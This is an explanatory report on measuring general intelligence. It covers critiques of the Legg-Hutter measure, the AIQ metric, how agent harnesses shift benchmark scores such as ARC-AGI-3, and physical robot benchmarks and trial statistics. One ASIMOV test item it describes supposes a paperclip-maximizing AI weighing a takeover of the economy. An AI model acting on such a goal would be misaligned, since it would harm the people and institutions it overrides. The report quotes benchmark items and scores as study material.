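The preference for simple exercises in the prototype has a theoretical origin. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without favouring any particular species or machine. Instead of choosing some tasks, they included every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

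Here E is the set of computable environments, and V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

The measure is a definition and can't be used as a test, because no program can compute K for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's formula can use a time-limited version of the measure as the inner score Υ.

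Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it is hard to see why it should also determine which tasks matter. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that under these weights, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen would presumably count for almost nothing.

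A deeper objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the program. Suppose that a text puzzle takes 10 bits on one machine and a balancing task takes 20. On another machine, which has built-in commands for physics but not for text, the puzzle takes 20 bits and the balancing task takes 10. A chat model that solves only the puzzle then beats a robot that can only balance by 1,024 to 1 on the first machine and loses by the same ratio on the second, even though neither system has changed.

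By a well-known theorem, switching machines changes K by at most a constant. This measure puts that constant in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. The theorem's bound is good enough for predicting sequences, because there the number of errors also changes by at most a constant.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much scores can depend on the machine used to set the weights. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score under the original measure. With a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy, even a foolish one, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. No sensible designer would choose such extreme machines, but they show that the mathematics alone cannot determine a ranking. A designer could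 require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

### Measuring the tests instead

A more practical approach is to start with existing tests and measure how they relate to each other. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) does this using two properties of each test, which it calls a domain.

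The first property, complexity, is measured by training many neural networks of different sizes on the domain, finding the smallest network that reaches each level of performance, and adding up those sizes across all levels. A domain is complex if even moderate scores need a large network. In checks of the measure, including more classes from a 100-class set of small photographs raised complexity, while duplicating the images in a set of handwritten digits left it unchanged.

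The second is dissimilarity. They mix two domains in different proportions, train a network on each mixture and compare its score with a weighted average of its scores on the separate domains. Dissimilarity is the area between the curves that these two values form as the proportions change. It was 0.00017 between the handwritten digits and themselves, where it should be zero, and 0.018 between the digits and a set of photographs.

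Pereyda and Holder use these figures to plot each domain as a point. Complexity determines its distance from the origin, and dissimilarity determines its direction. A system's score on the domain, between 0 and 1, moves the point towards the origin. The system's AIQ is the volume of the shape that the points enclose, so a near-copy of an existing domain adds almost nothing, while a hard and unusual one can add a lot. This is a clear improvement on a simple average, which designers can skew by including five versions of the same test.

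Pereyda and Holder chose the first six domains by intuition and then used the measures to place and weight them, although the measures could also guide the selection. Four domains were sets of images, and two were versions of a control problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The suite covered only about two dimensions of the space. In a separate comparison of five systems on three variations of the pole problem, the baseline system had the lowest average but ranked higher by AIQ.

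Volume has the same drawback as a geometric mean on a scale that starts at zero, because a zero in one area can make the whole score zero. If only the physical tests extended the shape in some direction, a chat model that scored zero on them would have a flat shape and so an AIQ of zero.

Both measures also depend on the networks that Pereyda and Holder train, a problem similar to the choice of reference machine, because a different set of networks could produce different distances and weights. They acknowledge this for dissimilarity and say that finding a measure that does not depend on the agents is an open problem. They add that their complexity values are relative and may drift over time, which would make it difficult to compare old domains with new ones. They have not yet applied AIQ to large language models.

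Pereyda and Holder turned the pole problem into an image task to put all six domains into one format. They ran a trained agent, recorded what it observed and which way it pushed, and had the networks predict the push. They say the framework does not require this conversion, but the conversion shows how easily a common interface can change the task. The networks no longer had to deal with the results of their own actions. A system could predict most of the pushes correctly and still drop the pole, because one wrong push changes every situation that follows.

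## How much of an agent's score comes from the software around the model?

The software between a model and a task, called a harness, can change the score even when the model and task stay the same. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of small grid-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, both published on the day the model launched.

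The games have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it finished.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features a developer designed for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary.

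| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At matching settings, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with low effort than with none, but this may be chance because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. With no reasoning effort (the bottom row), there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction probably explains much of the gain, although ARC Prize reports only the combined effect of the two features.

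ARC Prize treats GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness as the like-for-like figure for comparing developers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. Its table compares that score with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra's lead over Sol is still very large when both use the Standard harness, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

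### What the harness does during a run

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six parts that handle observations, context, control, actions, stored state and verification. During a run, these parts make at least five choices that can affect the score:

- What the model sees at each step. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.
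- Which tools the model has. More tools can be worse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.
- How the harness reads a reply. ARC Prize's harness accepts either ordinary text that contains the name of an available action or a structured message with exactly one action. One of the actions also needs two whole-number coordinates from 0 to 63. A harness that accepted only the structured form could reject a good move because of its punctuation.
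- What happens after an error. The harness can repeat a failed call, pass the error message to the model or return to an earlier saved state. If a website is busy for a second, one agent may lose the task while another with the same model never notices.
- When the run ends. A limit on steps or time can stop an agent that is close to finishing, and a harness can also accept "done" from a model that has barely started.

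Two runs can receive the same score even when one gets much further. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs of Sol that both scored zero on the same programming task, which was to make an old software package work with a new version of a library it uses. With Google's ADK harness, the agent issued six commands to inspect the files and got no further before time ran out. With LangGraph, it patched the code, built the package and checked the example in the documentation, but ran out of time before running the tests.

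### Models crossed with harnesses

Changing the harness for one model shows that harnesses matter, but not whether they matter equally for other models. Researchers need to run every model with every harness to find that out.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, built such a grid from four general-purpose harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) and four models, and repeated the runs. They ran all four models on four of the six benchmarks and three of the models on all six. Their 52,168 recorded runs also include some stress tests and two fixed systems that each paired a model with its developer's own harness. The tasks, tool permissions and budgets were the same throughout, but each harness kept its own prompts, memory management and rules for recovery and stopping.

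*When Agents Fail* separates solving a task from finishing properly. A run finishes properly if it ends normally and leaves something for the evaluator to score. An agent can finish properly with a wrong answer, or complete the work and then crash. The paper's Fit score measures how well a harness suits a model, and it counts only credit from runs that finish properly. Fit is the model's score with that harness divided by its best score with any of the harnesses, averaged across benchmarks. A Fit of 80 means that the model reached, on average, 80% of its best observed score.

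OpenCode came first on average across models, but the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. For a given model, the harness with the best task scores could also differ from the one that finished the most runs properly.

Wang and colleagues compared more harnesses but fewer models. They ran Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with nine harnesses each, using the same tools, step limits and time limits for each model.

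| Benchmark | Sol, lowest to highest score | GLM-5.3, lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA, web research | 56.4 to 58.1 | 5.8 to 38.5 |
| τ-bench, conversations that need tools | 35.3 to 84.7 | 15.7 to 63.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 63.0 to 76.5 | 40.7 to 54.3 |

On DeepSearchQA, a web research test, the harness made almost no difference to Sol's score, while GLM-5.3 scored more than six times as high with its best harness as with its worst. On τ-bench, the harness made a large difference to both models' scores. The τ-bench figures count only runs that passed a filter, so they may overstate the performance of a harness that often breaks down. But the filter can't explain the contrast between the models on DeepSearchQA, which is enough to rule out a fixed correction such as "subtract ten points for a good harness".

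*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models with seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, such as updating records and writing a matching report. For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points (25.9 with Goose, 65.1 with OpenCode), partly because of problems with tool selection.

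Sol came first with six of the seven harnesses, so its lead did not depend much on the choice of harness. But Kimi-K3 ranked ninth of the ten models with Claude Code and tied for third with OpenCode. Each combination of model, harness and task ran only once, so some of the smaller changes in rank are probably noise.

### The case for disclosing the harness

In May 2026, *Stop Comparing* argued that scores on long agent tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the harness, the software around the model, is disclosed. A score depends on both the model and the harness, but leaderboards usually credit it to the model. Two published scores often come from different harnesses, so a reader cannot tell whether the model or the harness caused the difference. Averaging over more benchmarks does not solve this, because there is no reason to expect the harness effects to cancel out.

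By this argument, a fair comparison of models requires either using the same harness for all of them or testing each model with several harnesses and reporting how much the results vary. Either way, developers should publish a "Harness Card" listing the tools, memory rules, retry policy, checks, limits and permissions.

The argument also includes a stronger claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that for long tasks and models of similar ability, changing the harness often moves scores at least as much as changing the model. *Stop Comparing* supports this partly with figures from other work. It cites Epoch AI for differences of up to 15 points between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. It also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a smaller version of the same test fell from 68% to 34% when a general harness replaced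 a specialised one.

GPT-5 also lost 34 points with that change, falling from 46% to 12%, so Sonnet 4.5 was 22 points ahead with both harnesses. If all models lose the same amount, a common harness still ranks them correctly. It can misrank them when it suits one model better than another.

*Stop Comparing* tested the thesis with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs each.

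| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal harness had no retries, checks or compression of old context. The improved one added retries, a shorter description of the tools and a search for relevant context. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated mistakes and could return to an earlier state. The variance between harnesses, averaged over the models, was 18.5 squared percentage points, which is 7.8 times the variance between models, averaged over the harnesses (2.4).

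These calculations are correct, but the ratio depends on which models and harnesses were in the grid. *Stop Comparing* used three models because they were close together on a public coding leaderboard, so the variance between models was likely to be small. The minimal harness was deliberately built without features that most commercial products have. Excluding that harness lowers the ratio to about 3.3.

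*Stop Comparing* also reports nine comparisons of two models under two harnesses. In six of them, the model that scores higher changes with the harness. Three of those six involve a gap of 0.5 points, or one success in 200 attempts.

The scores in Harness-Bench are useful for comparison because they come from widely used harnesses. Some of the variation in each grid comes from differences between the models' averages, and some from differences between the harnesses' averages. The rest comes from chance and the effects of particular pairings, such as Kimi-K3 with Claude Code.

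| Source of variation | *Stop Comparing*, three models | Harness-Bench, ten models | Harness-Bench, without its two weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 51% | 31% |
| Harness | 88% | 11% | 28% |
| Pairing and chance | 9% | 38% | 41% |

Across all ten models, the model affects the score far more than the harness does. Among the eight stronger models, the two matter about equally. This is consistent with a weak version of the thesis, that the harness often matters about as much as the model when the models are similar. It does not support a general rule that harnesses matter more than models, and *Stop Comparing* does not claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. Kimi-K3's move from ninth to joint third is reason enough to name the harness, whatever the ratio.

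Evidence is mixed on whether the harness will stop mattering as models improve. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). However, Astra is stronger than any of those models and still gained at least 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness. Stronger models may depend less on the harness for office work, where the task's files record much of the progress, than in a long game where they have to remember what they have learned.

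### One common harness, or each system's best?

Two obvious rules for a fair comparison are to run every model with the same software (the common-harness rule) and to run each model with the software that gives its best result (the own-harness rule).

The common-harness rule shows which model does better in one setting. It suits researchers who want to know whether a new model has improved, because the rest of the system stays fixed. But it favours models trained in similar settings. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, so a harness that discards it puts them at a disadvantage, even though it treats every model the same.

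The own-harness rule measures how good a system each developer can currently build. This is closer to what a customer buys, but it favours developers with the money and time to refine a harness, and those who try many harnesses have more chances of a lucky high score. A developer's own harness may not be the best one for its model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of nine harnesses, Sol got its highest τ-bench score with Anthropic's software kit, and OpenAI's own kit came last on a test of professional work.

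The two rules can also give almost the same result. Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested the choice on other tasks. Compared with using a single shared harness, this changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points, though the share of tasks with full credit rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. Picking each model's highest score from the published grid, without testing the choice on new tasks, would suggest an average gain of about one point over OpenCode. Most of that gain seems to come from selecting scores that were high by chance.

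The shared harness in that experiment was a complete product, while ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal. The disagreement over ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be more about whether a common harness should include ordinary memory features than about whether to use one at all. ARC Prize holds that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions. But human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions for people.

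ARC Prize now labels results from the official harness separately from those a model gets with its own harness. This keeps readers from mistaking a better harness for a better model, but only if both results exist for every model. Astra scores 62.7% with the official harness and 99.9% with its own. Sol scores 7.8% with the official harness. OpenAI's own figure for Sol, 38.3%, comes from the public games, where Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. Opus 5 scores 30.2% with the official harness, but TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia let it clear every level. Astra is therefore well ahead of Opus 5 when both use the official harness, but the two may be nearly tied when each uses its own.

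Reporting scores in two columns also doesn't settle which score should count. If a regulator required safeguards for any system that scored above 80% on a test of dangerous ability, and a model scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another, the higher score would be the safer guide, because a user could build or buy the better harness. A company that has already chosen its agent software should use the score for that software, if there is one. Researchers who want to know whether a training method worked need scores from the common harness.

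### When the harness is part of the system

A harness that only passes information between the model and the task can reasonably be treated as an interface, but some harnesses do much more. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained the strategy for the first environment, so the 97.1% mostly measured the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

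François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. He admits that using different settings for different developers may put them on unequal terms, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

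This is a sensible rule against cheating, and OpenAI's two settings satisfy it. They also add no information about the task, as a fair interface arguably should not, because they only return what the model has already received or produced. But a general-purpose harness can do part of the work that a test is meant to measure. Suppose a replanning test breaks one of an agent's tools, and the harness automatically switches to another tool that does the same job. The agent then recovers before the model receives any sign of the failure. Chollet's rule allows this because the harness contains nothing specific to the benchmark, but the score doesn't measure the model's ability to replan.

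The same problem would arise in GROW-AI's self-evaluation game, Your Own Judge. The full harness in *Stop Comparing* would handle much of the self-evaluation by checking each step, detecting repeated mistakes and returning to earlier states. Those features should count if GROW-AI assesses the complete agent, just as they would for a customer, but not if its score is meant to describe the model.

Tools that the model writes for itself are harder to classify. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run its own code in a closed environment. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. Astra did the programming, so it deserves more credit than if an engineer had given it a maze solver. But the harness let Astra run those programs, which the human players could not do, and ARC Prize says such results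 reflect the model and its tools together.

Whether a feature belongs to the interface therefore depends on what the test measures. Retrying a call after a dropped connection is part of the interface in a test of planning, but it is part of what is being scored in a test of recovery from faults. A domain-general test would have to settle this for each criterion before anyone runs it, because developers who already know their scores will prefer the classification that improves them.

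## Can robots and humanoids take the same test as software?

A robot's score reflects the model's decisions even less directly than a software agent's does, because cameras, motors, grippers and control programs also affect the result. Testers can include a robot in a common test by questioning the model that controls it, putting every system in the same simulated body, or running trials on real hardware.

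| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in text or pictures | Whether the controlling model knows what a robot should do | Live sensing, movement and timing, and every robot without a language model |
| One simulated body | How well a controller plans and moves in that body | The robot's own body, and whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware trials | What the complete robot does under the conditions of the trial | Systems without a body, and rare failures, because trials are few |

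GROW-AI's physical arenas could take any of these forms, and the choice would partly determine who passes.

### Asking the model instead of the robot

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used the first method for ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's benchmark of common-sense physical safety. Most items describe a situation, sometimes with a picture, and give an instruction. The model has to say whether the instruction is undesirable. The validation set contains 2,273 instructions or actions in 310 situations, of three kinds:

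- Injury items come from reports by American emergency departments, which a language model turned into everyday scenes. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard.
- Picture items show homes and offices. For most of them, an image generator added a hazard to an ordinary scene, such as a chainsaw on a table.
- Dilemmas set goals against each other. An AI with orders to make as many paper clips as possible has to choose between taking over the economy and using reasonable resources.

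This method is cheap and lets researchers test situations that nobody could safely stage with a real robot. Two models from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each got about 90% of the injury items right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini scored 83.6% across all types of item. Adding written safety rules to Gemini's prompt raised its injury score from 89.7% to as much as 94.7%, but Sermanet and colleagues tried several sets of rules, so the best result probably overstates the benefit slightly. The injury set has only 319 instructions, which gives a margin of error of at least 3 points, so the gap of less than a point between the two models doesn't show that either is better.

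A right answer shows that the model can recognise a dangerous written instruction. In a real kitchen, danger is more often a side effect of a movement the robot makes for another reason than the result of someone telling it to forget the guard or leave the stove on. The robot has to notice the danger through its cameras and stop in time. One ASIMOV item asks whether to place a finger under an object in a picture. A model can answer correctly without being able to track a moving finger, and its answer doesn't show how quickly the arm would brake.

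Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a model can often judge the computer-generated items from the text alone, without the image, so they made a second, smaller set by hand in which the answer depends on the image. They also tried a model on live video, where it correctly flagged using a knife on a hand but also flagged cutting a banana, which it classed as fragile.

The bigger problem for a domain-general test is that the text version would give the same score to a chat model and a humanoid running that model. An industrial arm with no language model can't take the text version.

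### Giving every system the same body

The Tong test, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), gives every system a body in a simulated home called TongSim. BIGAI's *General Testing* lists six dimensions (vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and value) and relates levels of ability to stages of childhood, such as ages three to four and five to six. The tasks include tidying a room and helping someone without being asked. The software can randomly generate new arrangements of objects, and children can do some of the same tasks for comparison.

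Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score on BIGAI's ranking for basic household tasks, at 24.53, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 21.54. On a second ranking, which uses tasks generated for each home, people score 74.74 and OpenAI's o3 scores 67.70. All three models date from 2025. Because the two rankings use different tasks, the scores do not show that models are good at one kind of housework and bad at another.

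Giving every system the same body is fair in that they all follow the same procedure, and it lets a chat model attempt physical tasks. But it means a humanoid is tested without its own body. Its walking controller suits the weight and motors of its own legs, and an industrial arm's program is mostly a list of positions for its own joints, so neither is much use in TongSim. A company with an excellent robot would do badly if its language model were mediocre, and a company with no robot could come first.

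*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by simulating a real home and a real robot, the AgiBot G1, which has two arms and a mobile base. It varied the home to make 50 layouts and combined 90 basic actions into 18 short tasks, such as hanging up a hat from the sofa, and eight long ones, such as tidying the whole sofa area.

They tested 11 learned control policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They also tested seven robot agents, in which a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex plans the work, checks it, or both. The agent can move the robot with program code, a learned policy or a mixture of the two. Every system ran each task 30 times. The table shows the best learned policy, InternVLA-A1.5, alone and with Codex running GPT-6 Astra.

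| | InternVLA alone | Codex plans, InternVLA moves | Codex with code | Codex with code and InternVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a stated task | 11.3 | 16.5 | 32.4 | 42.5 |
| Finding out what needs doing | 0.7 | 4.0 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Choosing the right object from context | 10.8 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 73.3 |
| Recovering from a failure | 23.2 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 38.6 |
| Coping with a disturbance | 44.2 | 44.8 | 27.1 | 50.8 |
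| Average of the five | 18.0 | 26.4 | 31.0 | 48.5 |
| Open-ended scenarios | 1.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 15.4 |

Averages ranged from 3.2 to 18.0 for the learned policies and from 23.3 to 48.5 for the robot agents. The agents with the lowest and highest averages both used GPT-6 Astra, so the software around the model matters for robots too.

The disturbance tasks come closest to testing replanning. In one, somebody moves a coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it. InternVLA alone did much better on these tasks than Codex with code, and adding Codex as a planner improved InternVLA's score by less than a point. A policy that reacts to each new image may cope with a moved object without anything resembling a plan. Whether that counts as replanning depends on the definition, and it would not be detected by checking a journal for a revised plan.

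Mao and colleagues score how well a robot finds out what needs doing by counting the relevant objects it touches, so a robot with a poor grip can still do well. This is a sensible way to give equal access, though the robot still has to get to the objects. The learned policies often moved erratically when started from an unfamiliar viewpoint, so their scores below 2 may partly reflect poor navigation.

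The open-ended scenarios are preparing dinner, hosting guests, getting ready to leave and tidying up. The robot gets no list of tasks and has to work out what the household needs. The best learned policy scored 2.0 and the best agent 15.4, although that agent scored 42.5 when somebody told it what to do. Errors add up over a long job. If a job needs four steps to work and each works 60% of the time, it succeeds only 13% of the time. Mao and colleagues found that the agents' planners often chose suitable tasks but the agents then got stuck on one, retrying it repeatedly, so a test that scored only the plans would have made them look far more capable.

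### When the benchmark does part of the work

Codex could call ready-made functions, such as one that moves the gripper to a given position, so it did not have to work out how to turn each joint of the simulated robot. Diao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERO-Agent* that a benchmark's tools for perception and control can supply part of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. If a function called "grasp the cup" finds the cup, plans the path and closes the fingers, a model only needs to know that the cup is the right object.

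They therefore had seven agents control a simulated arm with very little help. Each agent received camera images, distance measurements and readings from the arm, decided what to look at, and sent commands to move the arm by at most 5 cm in each direction. The agents had no ready-made function for recognising or picking up objects. Ten perception tasks required the agent to find the right object, such as the heaviest of several identical mugs, and then usually do something simple with it. Ten short tasks tested movement, from pressing a button to inserting a tube.

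| Agent | Found the right object | Completed the perception task | Easy short tasks | Hard short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

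The bottom four agents found the right object on nine of the ten tasks but completed zero to three of them. A quiz about which object to pick up would have put all seven agents within 10 points of each other. This is good evidence against using ASIMOV-style answers to predict movement, although the gap between finding the object and completing the task looks larger than it would in a single attempt, because a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts. An agent with a 50% chance each time would complete only about 12.5% of the tasks.

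Diao and colleagues also changed what three of the agents could sense. With colour images and basic positions, Astra succeeded on 30% of the short tasks. Adding force and speed readings raised this to 50%, and adding distance measurements raised it to 70%. Opus 5 stayed at 10% until it got the distance measurements, then rose to 30%. Astra's lead over Opus was 20 points with the simplest sensors and 40 with the full set. There were only ten tasks, so a 10-point difference is one task, but a robot with no depth camera to measure distance would be taking a harder test.

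*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use AI agents, calls the full set of these conditions the "execution contract". It has six parts, which the two benchmarks set differently.

| Part of the contract | RobotAgentBench | LIBERO-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decision: what the agent has to choose | In open-ended scenarios, which tasks to do and in what order | What to look at and how to build up each movement |
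| Executor: what turns the choice into movement | Code, a learned policy or both | The arm's standard controller |
| Feedback path: what comes back, and when | New observations and results as the robot acts | New observations after each batch of 1 to 50 actions |
| Observation access: what the agent can sense | Three colour cameras, the robot's state and a map that fills in gradually | Two camera views with distances, the arm's state and force readings |
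| Controller assistance: how much the software helps | Ready-made movement functions for agents that use code | No functions for whole tasks |
| Interaction budget: how much the agent may do | For coding agents, 200 replies per run | 30 minutes and a fixed number of submissions |

Astra scored 31.0 on RobotAgentBench when it used only code, and 45.0 out of 100 on LIBERO-Agent. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, their scoring and nearly every line of the contract, so these scores don't show that Astra handles a single arm better than a household robot.

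LIBERO-Agent's 30-minute limit includes the time the agent spends thinking. By contrast, ReactHuman, a safety test described by Qin and colleagues, pauses the simulation while the model decides how to respond to a sudden event. It therefore measures whether the model makes the right decision, but not whether a robot would make it in time.

Qin and colleagues recommend comparing systems under the same conditions and also testing complete systems. They say tests of complete systems should report everything the system used, including human help. The six-part list would also work for systems without a body. A chat model's contract is very short because the model has no controller. In a scripted industrial arm, the controller does almost everything and the agent decision is empty. Writing both contracts down would show readers how little the two tests have in common, though it would not make the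 scores comparable.

### How much can twenty trials show?

Simulation can't establish how a real body performs, although it may come close. Mao and colleagues ran three systems on matching tasks in the simulator and on a real AgiBot G1. Codex's average score fell from 34.2 in simulation to 31.9 on the real robot. The averages of two learned policies also fell, InternVLA's from 17.8 to 13.5 and OpenWAM-Alpha's from 8.5 to 8.2, so the ranking stayed the same. On the open-ended scenarios, however, OpenWAM-Alpha beat InternVLA 2.4 to 1.4 in simulation but lost 0.0 to 1.0 on the real robot. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. This was also a favourable case for simulation, because the researchers had copied the simulated home from the real one.

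Only many more trials could settle whether OpenWAM-Alpha's one-point lead in the simulator really becomes a one-point deficit on hardware. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this margin for a robot that succeeds half the time, the highest fall rate still plausible for a robot that never falls during the trials, and the time the trials would take at the pace Leet and colleagues reported for short automated tasks.

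| Trials | Margin of error at 50% success | Plausible fall rate after no falls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | Up to 14% | 45 minutes to 2 hours |
| 200 | ±7 points | Up to 1.5% | 7.5 to 20 hours |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | Up to 0.3% | 38 to 100 hours |

Comparing two robots is harder because both scores have sampling error. With 20 trials each, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points. Testers need nearly 400 trials per robot on a single task to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 60%.

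The number of trials affects fairness when every system faces the same pass mark. Suppose a system passes if it succeeds in at least half its trials. With 20 trials, a robot with a true success rate of 60% fails 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% passes 24% of the time. With 200 trials, each mistake happens less than 1% of the time. A chat model can easily take 200 questions, so luck would matter much more for a robot limited to 20 trials.

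The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same from trial to trial. On hardware, they often do not:

- Wear changes the robot. Gripper pads become smoother and cameras shift slightly, so a model that runs in the afternoon may have a worse robot than one that ran in the morning. Testers can alternate the models and repeat a reference task to detect any drift.
- Resets change the task. After each trial, a person or a machine has to put the cup back, and a centimetre can decide whether the next grasp works. Perfect resets have the opposite drawback, because 200 trials from one starting position say little about any other. A controller that replays a recorded motion could pass them all.
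- Safety limits change what the robot can do. A speed limit may prevent a humanoid from taking the quick step that would have saved its balance, and a tether that catches it hides how it would have landed.

Testers also need a rule for emergency stops, because leaving them out of the results rewards the more dangerous robot. A robot that succeeds in ten of 20 trials, fails in six and has to be stopped in four has a success rate of 50% if the stops count as failures and 62.5% if the testers leave them out.

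### Robots that repeat one job

Manufacturers build industrial robots for repeatability, which means returning to the same position and producing the same result thousands of times. The buyer fixes the task, and engineers arrange the parts, lighting and fences around it. Tests of these robots usually reflect this emphasis on repeating a fixed task in a controlled setting.

Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro describe many such tests in a chapter for the OECD, including evaluation campaigns in which the American standards institute NIST and the French testing laboratory LNE test many systems on set tasks. NIST's assembly boards require a robot to insert pegs, mesh gears, thread nuts, fit belts and route cables. Other methods are narrower, such as a standard for driverless vehicles that checks little about docking beyond how precisely the vehicle lines up with the docking point. LNE also tested walking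 robots in a climate chamber, where their success rate on stairs ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the temperature.

Many teams carefully program the robot for the assembly board in advance, so a high score shows good engineering and a precise arm. A robot that scores well without this preparation has shown that it can work out the job for itself. Success rates are higher with advance programming. Messina and colleagues estimated a few years ago that fully autonomous robots succeed less than 20% of the time on the first board and less than 10% on the other two.

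Messina and colleagues also compared eight campaigns with 36 AI benchmarks. The campaigns were closer to real conditions, but fewer of them had automated scoring, exact reproducibility or high reliability, probably partly because these are harder to achieve in realistic tests.

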